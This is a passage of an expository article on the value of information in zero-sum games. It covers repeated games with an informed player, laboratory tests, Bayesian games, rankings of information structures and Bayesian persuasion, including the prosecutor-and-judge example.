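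The row player may get the same payoff without revealing anything. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, constructs such an equilibrium for the running example. The row player always chooses Top in both states, while the column player alternates between Right and Middle. The average payoff is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 in state 1 and (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 in state 2. A column player who believes that the states are equally likely would rather stay with Right, because the expected payoff against Top would then be 0. But the row player would respond by switching to the lottery, and would secure 1 per round from then on. This threat of disclosure is enough to keep the column player alternating. A principal whose players meet only once can't use such a threat, and has to disclose something.

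### Partial knowledge, impatience and changing states

The theorem also covers a row player who receives only a noisy signal about the state. In *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) treat each possible signal as a state, average the payoffs over what the signal leaves uncertain, and apply the original result. The row player can produce only the splits that the signal makes possible. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that one kind of signal is at least as good as another in every such long game if and only if the second is a garbled version of the first. They also consider signals that tell the row player which group of states contains the true one. A finer grouping never lowers the long-run value, and any pattern of values that satisfies this condition arises in some game.

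Players may also care more about early rounds than late ones. If each round of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by δ, the value falls towards cav val(λ) as δ approaches 1, and the known bound on the error is of order √(1 − δ). *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (Shaiderman, 2025) gives a tighter bound, of order (1 − δ) log(1/(1 − δ)), for games in which the state keeps changing at random, the row player observes each change, and the initial state gradually ceases to matter. In these games, what the column player learns goes out of date, and the long-run value no longer depends on the prior.

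Researchers have also begun to compute belief splits fast enough to use them during play. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) covers linear-quadratic differential games, in which two players steer moving objects with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs. At each point in time, the informed player needs to choose among no more actions than there are possible payoff types, which keeps the tree of beliefs manageable. The algorithm adjusts the splits by gradient descent and, for each choice of splits, solves the remaining control problem exactly. With ten time steps and eight numbers describing the players' positions and velocities, re-solving took about 0.07 seconds on average.

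One of their tests is a game in which the informed player heads for one of two targets and the opponent doesn't know which. The algorithm recovered the known solution, which is to move identically for either target until a critical time, about halfway through, and then reveal the target completely. In the repeated game, the row player can do all the revealing in the first round, because the payoff counts every round equally and each round is negligible in a long game. In the target game, much of the payoff depends on where the players end up, so the informed player does better by waiting.

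### When both players know something

Suppose now that the state has two independent parts. The row player knows one, with prior p, and the column player knows the other, with prior q. Let val(p, q) be the value of the averaged game when neither uses private knowledge. The row player wants to split p to raise the payoff, and the column player wants to split q to lower it.

In the infinitely long game, the row player can guarantee at most cav_p vex_q val(p, q), where the subscripts show which belief each envelope acts on. The column player can hold the payoff down to vex_q cav_p val(p, q), but no lower. In the first expression, the column player chooses a split of q after seeing how p has been split, and in the second the order is reversed. Going second can help, so the first expression can be smaller than the second, in which case the infinite game has no value.

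Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1971 that the difficulty is confined to the infinite game. With discounting, the game always has a value, and as the players become more patient it converges to a limit v(p, q). This limit is the only continuous function that satisfies both

v = cav_p min(val, v) and v = vex_q max(val, v).

Tomala sketches how the row player secures v. While val at the current beliefs is at least v, the row player reveals nothing, because playing this way already yields at least v. Once val drops below v, the row player switches to an optimal strategy for the discounted game.

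The equations contain the earlier theorem as a special case. If the column player has no private knowledge, there is no q to split, and the second equation reduces to v = max(val, v). So v is at least val everywhere, which means min(val, v) equals val and the first equation becomes v = cav val.

(Rida Laraki showed in 2001 that v is also the limiting value of a simpler game in which the players do nothing but split beliefs, which makes them much like rival principals.)

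### One informed player against two opponents

An informed player may also play a separate zero-sum game against each of two opponents and collect the sum of the payoffs. Both opponents see all the moves, so a move that suits one game may reveal too much in the other, a problem Pahl calls information spillover. Each opponent can hold the informed player to the long-run value of their own game, which is given by its envelope, so the informed player can get at most the sum of the two envelopes.

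Pahl combines two of the games used above. The informed player plays the diagonal game against the first opponent, where revealing nothing is best and earns 1/4, and the running example against the second, where the best split earns 1. Both games depend on the same state, and the prior is even. If the informed player splits the belief into 1/4 and 3/4 to earn 1 in the running example, the first opponent's belief moves too, and the informed player earns only 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 in the diagonal game. The total is 19/16, less than the 5/4 obtained by adding the best results from each game alone.

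In this case the informed player can avoid the loss. Each game has an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals nothing and gets the game's full long-run value, such as the alternation between Right and Middle described above. Pahl proves that whenever both games have such an equilibrium, the informed player can reach the sum of the envelopes. Every payoff from 19/16 to 5/4 is then an equilibrium payoff, although each game separately has a single value.

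A principal who makes one public announcement to the players of both games can't do this. The principal's best total is 19/16, the value of the concave envelope of the sum of the two val functions. So the equivalence between a principal and an informed player doesn't carry over to several games at once.

Sometimes the informed player can't avoid the loss either. In the first game of Pahl's second example, the informed player wins 1 for choosing the row that suits the state and loses 1 for choosing the other, whatever the opponent does. The second game is the diagonal one. The two games' envelopes are 1 and 1/4, but the only equilibrium payoff is 1. To earn 1 in the first game, the informed player must keep choosing the right row, which reveals the state and makes the diagonal game worth 0. Threats don't help, because the first opponent's choice doesn't affect the payoff in the first game.

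### Using and hiding knowledge in the laboratory

Jacquemet and Koessler tested the theory with paid volunteers at the University of Strasbourg in June 2007. They published the study in 2013, but the details and figures below come from their 2011 working paper. Subjects played in fixed pairs and kept the same role throughout. Each pair played one type of game 20 times, four times at each length from one to five rounds, always with an even prior. Subjects learned the state and their payoffs at the end of each game.

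The experiment used three games. Thirty-three pairs played the diagonal game with payoffs multiplied by 10, where the informed player should hide the state if the game is long. Eleven pairs played the rescaled running example, where the informed player should partly reveal the state. Twelve pairs played a game in which the row that suits the state pays 4 or 6, depending on the column, and the other row pays nothing, so the informed player should always use the knowledge. A control group played the diagonal game with neither player informed.

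The table gives the average payoff per round to the row player, with the theoretical value in brackets.

| Game | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full revelation** | 4.71 (5.00) | 4.65 (4.50) | 4.40 (4.33) | 4.36 (4.25) | 4.21 (4.20) | 4.00 |
| **Diagonal** | 4.62 (5.00) | 3.14 (3.75) | 3.53 (3.33) | 3.09 (3.21) | 2.65 (3.07) | 2.50 |
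| **Running example** | 5.52 (6.00) | 5.22 (4.50) | 4.45 (4.50) | 4.60 (4.50) | 4.75 (4.50) | 4.50 |
| **Diagonal, no one informed** | 2.19 (2.50) | 2.50 (2.50) | 2.85 (2.50) | 2.47 (2.50) | 2.10 (2.50) | 2.50 |

Three of the fifteen averages for informed players differ from the theory at the 5% level: those for two rounds of the diagonal game and for one and two rounds of the running example. Two of the games had only 11 or 12 pairs, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the theory is exactly right. The broad pattern is more convincing, since payoffs mostly fell as the games got longer and informed players in the diagonal game did better on average than the control group at every length.

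Informed subjects used their knowledge well but often failed to hide it. In the full-revelation game, they chose the row that suited the state at least 94% of the time. In the diagonal game, they should have chosen it about half the time until the last round, but in the first round of the two-round games they chose it 89% of the time, which helps explain the low payoff there. They were more careful when they had more to lose. In the five-round games, the share rose from 58% in the first round to 71%, 74%, 85% and finally 98%. Nick Feltovich's earlier experiments with a two-round version also found that informed players overused their knowledge.

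This overuse could have greatly reduced the informed players' scores. In five rounds of the diagonal game, a row player who always chooses the row that suits the state should average only 1 point, less than half of what an uninformed player can secure. The subjects averaged 2.65, partly because they sometimes hid the state and partly because their opponents didn't fully exploit the clues. When the informed player's earlier moves had pointed to the true state at least half the time, the uninformed player earned 7.8 of the 10 points available per round.

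Uninformed players also made mistakes in the running example. They should start with Right, and mostly did. They should abandon it in the last round, when the informed player no longer has a reason to hide the state, but they still chose it in 34% to 39% of the games with more than one round. After a row that suits the state, Right gives the informed player 6 points and the correct reply gives 3. This helps explain why informed players scored more in the two-round games than the theory predicts.

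Because the prior was always even, the experiment couldn't test whether the value is concave in the prior.

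## Bayesian games with private information: who gains from knowing more

In a one-round game, an informed row player has no later payoffs to protect and can use the knowledge freely. This is the standard Bayesian game, in which each player may know something the other doesn't, and nobody chooses who knows what. Game theorists call a player's private information their type. A type can be the state itself or a noisy clue to it.

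An information structure u lists the probabilities u(θ, c, d) that the state is θ, the row player's type is c and the column player's type is d. Both players know u, but each sees only their own type. A strategy assigns a mixture of rows or columns to each of a player's possible types. With finitely many types and moves, the minimax theorem applies and the game has a value, V(u). Public disclosure is the special case in which c and d are always the same announcement.

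### When only one player knows the state

Suppose the row player knows the state and the column player knows only the prior. By the minimax theorem, we can find the value by letting the column player fix a mixture y first and the row player reply. The column player can't vary y with the state. The row player can vary the row, and so earns max_i (A^θ y)_i in state θ. Hence

V_row(λ) = min over y of Σ λ_θ max_i (A^θ y)_i.

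For a fixed y, the maxima don't depend on the prior λ, so the sum is linear in λ. V_row is the minimum of these linear functions over y, so it is concave.

If only the column player knows the state, the row player has to use one mixture x throughout, and

V_col(λ) = max over x of Σ λ_θ min_j (x^T A^θ)_j.

This is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, also find concave and convex structure when both players have private information. They split the joint distribution of types into the distribution of one player's type and the conditional probabilities of the other player's type given it. If the conditional probabilities are held fixed, the value is concave in the maximising player's distribution and convex in the minimising player's.

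In the running example, let the column player choose Left, Middle and Right with probabilities l, m and r. An informed row player picks Top in state 1 and earns 4l + 2r, or Bottom in state 2 and earns 4m + 2r. The average is 4pl + 4(1 − p)m + 2r, so the column player picks the cheapest of 4p, 4 − 4p and 2. The smaller of the first two is never above 2, which leaves

V_row(p) = min{4p, 4 − 4p}.

The graph is a tent with its peak of 2 at p = 1/2.

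Suppose the column player is informed and the row player chooses Top with probability x. The row player's expected payoffs from the three columns are 4, 0 and 4x − 2 in state 1, and 0, 4 and 2 − 4x in state 2. In each state, the column player can choose a column that gives the row player 0 or less. The row player can guarantee at least 0 in both states by choosing x = 1/2, so V_col(p) = 0 for every p.

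### Five values in a fixed order

In every zero-sum game and at every prior,

V_col ≤ vex val ≤ val ≤ cav val ≤ V_row.

The three middle terms are the payoffs from the worst public scheme for the row player, from silence, and from the best public scheme. For the right-hand end, take any mixture y of the column player. Choosing the best row separately in each state pays at least as much as choosing one row for all of them:

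Σ λ_θ max_i (A^θ y)_i ≥ max_i Σ λ_θ (A^θ y)_i = max_i (A^λ y)_i ≥ val(λ).

Since this holds for every y, V_row is at least val everywhere. V_row is also concave, so it is at least cav val, the smallest concave function that is at least val everywhere. The same argument with the players exchanged proves the left-hand end.

With an even prior, the games of the earlier sections have these values:

| Game | V_col | vex val | val | cav val | V_row |
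|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Diagonal matrices | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Diagonal matrices, signs changed | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Column makes no difference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last two games, but not the first two, a public scheme does as well for the row player as private knowledge of the state. Whether information helps also depends on the prior. In the running example with p at or below 1/4, val, cav val and V_row all equal 4p, so full private knowledge gains the row player nothing. The column player chooses Left and loses 4p on average, whatever the row player knows.

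### What the row player loses when the opponent hears too

In the running example with an even prior, the row player gets 1 under the best public scheme and 2 with private knowledge. The column player does better by 1 under the public scheme because they can use the announcement too.

Suppose the announcement matches the true state with probability q, and only the row player hears it. The row player follows it, choosing Top after "1" and Bottom after "2". The column player then loses 2 on average with Left or Middle, and 4q − 2 with Right. Since 4q − 2 is never more than 2, Right is always a best reply, and the value is 4q − 2. If both players hear the announcement, the value is the smaller of 4q − 2 and 4 − 4q, as calculated earlier. If only the column player hears it, the value is 0 at every q, because the column player can lose no more than 0 on average by always choosing Right, and the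 row player can guarantee an average of at least 0 by tossing a fair coin between the rows.

| Accuracy q | Both hear | Only the row player hears | Only the column player hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the accuracy q is at most 3/4, the row player loses nothing by announcing the news, because the column player would choose Right anyway. Above 3/4, a column player who doesn't hear the announcement can't tell whether Left or Middle is safe, and at q = 1 they lose 2 whichever column they choose.

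The table also shows, oddly, that hearing an accurate announcement is worth 2 to the column player if the row player hears it too, but nothing if the row player doesn't. At this prior, an uninformed row player can't hurt even an uninformed column player, so the column player benefits from the information only when the row player also has it.

### Why extra private information can't hurt in a zero-sum game

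Give the row player an additional private signal and change nothing else. Every strategy the row player had before is still available, because the row player can ignore the signal, and it earns the same as before against every strategy of the column player. The column player's strategies are the same as before. The value is

V(u) = max over row strategies of min over column strategies of the expected payoff,

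and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. So the row player's payoff doesn't fall. By the same argument, an extra private signal for the column player never raises it.

The argument holds even if the column player knows that the row player has received a signal, because the row player can still use the old strategy, which secures the old value against any reply.

It also covers signals that are less noisy rather than more numerous. To garble a signal is to replace it by another, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the original. If π(s|θ) is the probability of signal s in state θ, a garbling has the form

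π'(s'|θ) = Σ_s π(s|θ) Q(s'|s).

A player who holds a signal can privately draw a garbled version of it and act on that, so the original is at least as good as the garbled version. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse for a person deciding alone in the early 1950s: if one signal is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first.

If a principal can speak to each player separately, the best scheme for the row player is to tell the row player everything and the column player nothing. In any information structure with prior λ, telling the row player the state can't lower the row player's payoff, and neither can then removing all of the column player's information. The row player may still hold another signal, but given the state it is independent of the column player's actions, so the row player can use it only to randomize. The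 payoff is then V_row(λ), which a linear program can compute. No information structure gives the row player more than V_row(λ) or less than V_col(λ).

This procedure is the same in every zero-sum game, so the principal can follow it without knowing the payoffs. Kamien and colleagues characterise the outcomes an informed outsider can bring about in two-person zero-sum games, and derive a formula for the value of the outsider's information.

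### How information does hurt

A public signal enlarges both players' sets of strategies. The maximum in the formula for V(u) runs over more row strategies, but the minimum runs over more column strategies too, and the result can go either way. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give a small example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
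| **State 1, Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **State 1, Bottom** | 0 | 0 |
| **State 2, Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **State 2, Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability of state 1, the averaged game has 1 and 1 − p on its diagonal and a value of (1 − p)/(2 − p). If both players learn the state, the row player gets 0 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, or (1 − p)/2 on average. If only the row player learns it, the value is the smaller of 1/2 and 1 − p. At an even prior, the row player earns 1/3 when neither player knows the state. This rises by 1/6 to 1/2 if only the row player learns the state, and falls by 1/12 to 1/4 if both players learn it.

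Outside zero-sum games, even private information can hurt the player who receives it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). A card is red or black with equal probability. The first player guesses the colour aloud, then the second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2.

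Now suppose only the first player sees the card, and the second player knows this. The second player will copy an honest guess, and a dishonest one gains the first player nothing, so both again get $2. The first player has lost a dollar by looking. If they had looked in secret, they would have named the true colour, the second player would have named the other, and the first player would have won $6. Lehrer and Rosenberg credit Abraham Neyman with pointing out in 1991 that a player may want to avoid information because other players would know they had it.

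This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because a player can guarantee the value however the opponent reacts. It may also be absent in games where the players' interests largely coincide. Bassan and colleagues show that more information benefits every player in games with a unique Pareto payoff profile, meaning a single combination of payoffs from which no player's payoff can be raised without lowering another's.

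### When two information structures are worth the same

In *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games*, a manuscript that circulated from 2001, Gossner and Mertens (2020) prove that two information structures give the same value in every zero-sum game if and only if they are informationally equivalent. They also construct a canonical representative for each class of equivalent structures.

Some equivalences are trivial, such as renaming the signals. For a less trivial example, suppose the two states are equally likely and the row player sees the result of a fair coin toss. The column player sees the same face in state 1 and the opposite face in state 2. Neither player learns anything about the state from their own observation, but the two observations together reveal it.

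In a zero-sum game, these signals don't help either player. If the row player ignores their coin, the column player's coin is useless too, so the row player secures val(1/2). Likewise, the column player can hold the payoff to val(1/2) by ignoring theirs. Partners with a common interest could do much better. If they win a prize for naming the same face in state 1 and different faces in state 2, they can always win by each naming the face they see.

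In *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) show that giving both players extra signals has little effect on the value of a zero-sum game if the signals are nearly uninformative for each player separately. If each player learns at most ε from their own signal about the state and the opponent's earlier information, in a measure based on conditional probabilities, then adding both signals changes the value by at most ε in any such game with payoffs between −1 and 1.

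They also show that two structures with finitely or countably many signals are worth the same in every zero-sum game exactly when they give the same joint distribution of the state and the players' hierarchies of beliefs. A player's hierarchy consists of a belief about the state, a belief about the opponent's belief about the state, and so on. In the coin example, both players always think the states are equally likely and know that the other does too, so their hierarchies are the same as when they are told nothing.

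### Which patterns of value can occur

Lehrer and Rosenberg asked the reverse question in the same 2003 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2006. They considered an observer who sees how a game's value responds to information but does not see the payoffs, and asked which responses would be inconsistent with every zero-sum game.

As in their study of repeated games, an informed player learns which group of states contains the true one. The groups, or cells, form a partition P. If both players learn the cell, a function V of partitions is the value of some zero-sum game if and only if it is additively separable, meaning that there is a function v of sets of states for which

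V(P) = Σ v(B), summed over the cells B of P.

The prior can be any that gives every state positive probability.

Additivity is necessary because the players solve a separate game in each cell, but it restricts very little. With two or three states, any assignment of numbers to partitions satisfies it. With four states, it requires the gain from splitting the cell {1, 2} to be the same whether or not the players can tell state 3 from state 4. Within this limit, successive pieces of public information may help the row player, then harm them, then help them again, by any amounts.

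The proof uses a fact from Lehrer and Rosenberg's work on repeated games: any polynomial in the probabilities of the states is the val function of some finite game. The diagonal game, with val(p) = p(1 − p), is one example. To produce a given V, one can choose a polynomial that equals v(B) divided by the prior probability of B at the belief the players hold after learning B. Such a polynomial exists because there are only finitely many of these beliefs. The same fact means that a principal can't rely on val having any general shape, since it can have many peaks and valleys. Lehrer and Rosenberg characterized val functions exactly for two states but left the question open for more than two.

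If only the row player learns the cell, the condition is monotonicity, as in the long repeated game. A function of partitions is the value of some one-round game if and only if it never falls when the partition becomes finer. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove this by reducing the game to single-person decision problems. By fixing a mixture, the column player in effect chooses which of these problems the row player faces. The value is therefore a minimum of finitely many single-person values, just as V_row is a minimum over y.

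The value of information to a single person must satisfy further conditions. Itzhak Gilboa and Lehrer showed in 1991 that it must be additively separable and must meet a second condition, which reflects that an action available in a large cell remains available in every smaller one. Additivity can fail when there is an opponent. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the row player knows whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The column player secretly picks one of two quizzes. In the first, states 1 and 2 pay the row player 2 for naming the state correctly and −2 for naming the other one of the pair, and states 3 and 4 pay nothing. The second quiz does the same for states 3 and 4. A row player who can tell 1 from 2 but not 3 from 4 gets 0, because the column player picks the second quiz. A row player who can tell 3 from 4 but not 1 from 2 also gets 0, because the column player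 picks the first. A row player who can tell all four states apart gets 1, so the two pieces of information are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

### Ranking one information structure above another

Gossner and Mertens had left open when one structure is better than another for the row player in every game. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, solved this in a note of four pages. Write ρ·u for the structure u after ρ garbles the row player's type, and v·κ for the structure v after κ garbles the column player's type. Then, for finite structures,

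V(u) ≥ V(v) in every zero-sum game if and only if ρ·u = v·κ for some garblings ρ and κ.

In words, u is better for the row player if making the row player worse informed in u gives the same structure as making the column player worse informed in v. One direction follows from monotonicity in a single line:

V(u) ≥ V(ρ·u) = V(v·κ) ≥ V(v).

For the other direction, we need a game whose value is higher under v than under u whenever no such garblings exist. The structures ρ·u form a closed, bounded and convex set, and so do the structures v·κ. If the two sets have no point in common, some linear function is strictly higher everywhere on the second set than anywhere on the first. Use its coefficients g(θ, c, d) as the payoffs of a game in which each player names a type, so that a strategy is a garbling. Under v, a row player who names their true type gets at least the function's minimum on the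 second set. Under u, a column player who names their true type holds the row player to at most its maximum on the first set. V(v) is therefore higher than V(u) in this game. Gensbittel and colleagues use a version of this argument to extend the theorem to countably many types.

When the players' types are independent given the state, the condition splits into two separate conditions, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note. The row player's signal in v must be a garbling of their signal in u, and the column player's signal in u must be a garbling of their signal in v. Blackwell's theorem is the case in which the column player has no information and no choice of action.

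Pęski's theorem implies that a principal with only a public channel can't rank schemes that split the prior differently without knowing the payoffs. Suppose u and v are both public schemes and ρ·u = v·κ. Considering only what the column player hears, the announcement in u is a garbling of the one in v, and considering only what the row player hears, the reverse is true. Each is then a garbling of the other, which happens only if they produce the same split of the prior. So if two public schemes have different splits, the row player does better under the first in some games and under the second in others, even when the two schemes are silence and full disclosure.

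### How large the differences can be

Gensbittel and colleagues also measure how far apart two structures are. Among all games with payoffs between −1 and 1, the largest possible excess of V(v) over V(u) is

min over ρ and κ of Σ |ρ·u − v·κ|,

where the sum runs over all combinations of state and types. When there are finitely many types, this is a convex optimisation problem, so nobody has to search through games.

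Let u be silence and v the public three-in-four announcement, with two equally likely states. The minimum is then 1/2. A game in which the row player wins 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong attains it, because the announcement raises the value from 0 to 1/2. Payoffs in the running example range from −2 to 4, three times as wide a range as in the guessing game, so the announcement can raise the value of any game with that range by at most 3/2. It raises the value of the running example by 1.

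For structures with the same prior λ, the largest possible difference in value is 2(1 − max_θ λ_θ). It occurs when only the row player knows the state in one structure and only the column player knows it in the other. With an even prior over two states, this bound is 1. Scaled to the running example's payoff range, it is 3, while the actual difference V_row − V_col is 2. The bound shrinks as the prior becomes more lopsided, because there is less uncertainty about the state.

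By the same measure, pieces of information can compete with or reinforce each other. The worth of an extra signal is defined as the most it can change the value in any game with payoffs between −1 and 1. If a player already has one signal that is independent of all the other signals given the state, a second signal is worth no more to them than it would have been without the first. This result concerns the largest effect over all games, so the second signal may well be worth more in a particular game, as in the example of the two quizzes. Under a similar independence condition, a player's signal is worth at least as much when the opponent becomes better informed. In the running example, too, the column player's knowledge becomes valuable only once the row player has some.

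In some non-zero-sum games, small doubts about what others know have large effects. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's email game of 1989. One player knows the state, and if it is state 1, a message goes to the other player. Each message received triggers an automatic confirmation, until one gets lost. However small the chance ε of losing each message, the players in Rubinstein's coordination game can't achieve what they would if the state were common knowledge. For zero-sum games, by contrast, Gensbittel and colleagues prove that if each player is at least 1 − ε sure of the state with probability at least 1 − ε, the value is within 20ε of its value under common knowledge. So a principal who wants full disclosure gets nearly the full-disclosure payoff even from a slightly unreliable channel.

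Information structures need not converge as two players receive longer chains of private signals. The same paper constructs a random sequence of numbers whose first term is correlated with the state. One player sees the odd-numbered terms and the other sees the even-numbered ones. As both see more of the sequence, the structures stay a fixed distance apart: for any two of them, some game with payoffs between −1 and 1 has values that differ by at least 2 × 10^−17. The paper reports a strong suspicion that the true figure is much larger. For a person deciding alone, by contrast, the values always converge as signals accumulate. This construction gave a negative answer to the last open problem of three that Mertens posed in 1986.

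### Information on both sides, and infinitely many states

*Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (2010) studies games in which each player has their own type, which affects the payoffs. According to the 2009 working paper, each player receives a partial signal about their own type and learns nothing about the other's. De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that a function measures the value of information in such a game if and only if each player gains from knowing more, in Blackwell's sense, and the function is concave on the space of conditional probabilities.

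The concavity arises for the same reason as that of V_row. When the column player's strategy is fixed, the row player's payoff is an average over the beliefs the row player might come to hold, and a minimum of such averages is concave. Lehrer and Rosenberg's theorem on one-sided partitions didn't need concavity, because no partition produces a distribution of beliefs that is an average of those from other partitions.

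Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend Pęski's ordering to infinite spaces. The state, signals and moves may be real numbers, vectors or, more generally, elements of standard Borel spaces. The ordering again rests on garbling each player's information, and it follows that more information still can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game.

Infinite games need extra conditions because they may have no value. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if the sets of moves are compact and the payoff is bounded and, in each state, continuous in the moves. The ordering also requires the joint distribution of the state and signals to have a density relative to one in which all of them are independent. This excludes the case in which both players hear the same number drawn from a continuum. There, a sequence of strategies under which the players act independently given the number can approach a limit in which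 their moves are correlated in a way they can't produce by acting separately. A public scheme with finitely many announcements satisfies the assumption, and the principal never needs more than that when there are finitely many states.

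## Persuasion and information design since 2011: the principal becomes a designer

Gossner, Mertens and Pęski compared the information that players might hold, without asking who would supply it. In 2011 Kamenica and Gentzkow studied the supplier. In their model, a sender commits to a signalling scheme, and a single receiver hears the announcement and acts. They acknowledge that their mathematics is very close to Aumann and Maschler's, and the sender's best payoff is again a concave envelope. They added a sender with a stake in the receiver's action and a receiver who knows the sender's aims.

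### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly.

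The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. The judge hears "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of that comes from guilty defendants, so the report raises her belief in guilt to 1/2. At 1/2 she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she then convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent.

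| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the belief μ is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The concave envelope of this payoff is 2μ for μ up to 1/2, so its value at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

An acquitted defendant is certainly innocent, and after a "guilty" report the judge is only just willing to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features are quite general. If the judge were more than willing to convict, the prosecutor could add a few more innocent defendants to the "guilty" reports without changing her verdict. Only the second feature has a counterpart in the running example. At the best posteriors, 1/4 and 3/4, the column player is indifferent between two columns, but neither announcement makes anyone certain of the state.

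Both examples also need a scheme that randomises. With only two states, a scheme that never randomises amounts to silence or full disclosure, and would give the prosecutor at most 30% and the row player nothing. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, call schemes that mix states at random "misinformation", even though the sender follows the published rule.

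The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the investigation, though her errors change from acquitting the guilty to convicting the innocent. No scheme could have harmed her, since she decides alone and can ignore the report. The prosecutor therefore gains without making her worse off, whereas in the running example every gain to the row player is a loss to the column player.

### A test for whether disclosure can help

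Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender always gains if two conditions hold. First, there must be some belief that the sender, if he held it, would rather share than leave the receiver to act as she does at the prior. Second, the receiver's action must stay the same when her belief moves slightly from the prior. The sender can then induce the belief he would share some of the time, and balance it with a slightly worse belief that leaves her action unchanged.

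The same reasoning works for a public announcement to two players if their equilibrium strategies don't change near the prior. In the running example, they play Bottom and Right at p = 0.4. If they kept these strategies at a belief of 3/4, the row player would get 2 − 4 × 3/4 = −1, but val(3/4) is 1, so the principal can gain by disclosing some information. At p = 0.1, where silence is best, there is no such gain at any belief.

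A single receiver with finitely many actions meets the second condition at almost every prior, but players in a matrix game often fail it because they mix, and the mixture changes with their belief. In the diagonal game, the row player chooses Top with probability 1 − p, so any news changes how they play.

### What commitment assumes, and what it is worth

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on commitment. Without it, the prosecutor would report "guilty" even when an investigation cleared the defendant, so the judge would ignore the report and acquit everyone. If the prosecutor instead knows the truth and can withhold evidence but not fake it, the prosecutor produces proof whenever the defendant is guilty, the judge takes missing proof as a sign of innocence, and the conviction rate is 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any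 other communication game, so 60% is an upper limit however the two communicate.

They also argue that the assumption is weaker than it looks. The sender needn't be able to discover everything, because we can define the state as the most informative result the sender could obtain. Under an optimal scheme, the sender never wants to investigate further after seeing the result. Even if the sender can hide results, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as with full honesty, provided that the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design* that the principal doesn't have to learn the state either. For example, a doctor can choose a diagnostic test of known accuracy without ever finding out the patient's true condition.

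Some institutions come close to imposing commitment. The US Supreme Court's ruling in Brady v. Maryland obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone, and schools publish grading policies before they grade. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the legal example is imperfect, because the prosecutor must also report an unexpected witness who comes forward, even if this spoils the design.

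Lacking commitment may hurt a principal less in a zero-sum game. With the three-in-four announcement in the running example, the column player can toss a fair coin between Middle and Right after "high", and between Left and Right after "low". These are equilibrium replies. In state 1, "high" leads to Top and gives the row player 0 or 2, while "low" leads to Bottom and gives 4 or −2. Both average 1, and the same holds in state 2. The principal therefore has no reason to depart from the announced probabilities, and the row player gets the full 1 without commitment. But in another equilibrium, the players ignore all announcements and the row player gets 0. Commitment rules this out because the published scheme fixes what each announcement means.

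### Two meanings of zero-sum persuasion

"Zero-sum persuasion" can mean that the sender is the receiver's opponent, or that the sender is a third party informing two players who oppose each other. The sender's best policy may be quite different in the two cases.

Suppose first that the sender gets v(θ, a) when the receiver takes action a in state θ, and the receiver gets −v(θ, a). Kazıklı and colleagues prove that silence is then optimal. At belief μ the receiver picks whichever action is worst for the sender, so the sender gets

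s(μ) = min over a of Σ μ_θ v(θ, a).

Let μ be the average tμ' + (1 − t)μ'', and let a be the receiver's choice at μ. At μ' the receiver picks the action that is worst for the sender there, so s(μ') is at most Σ μ'_θ v(θ, a). The same holds for μ''. Hence

t s(μ') + (1 − t) s(μ'') ≤ Σ μ_θ v(θ, a) = s(μ),

so s is concave and the sender can't gain by disclosing anything. This is the earlier game in which the row player has only one row.

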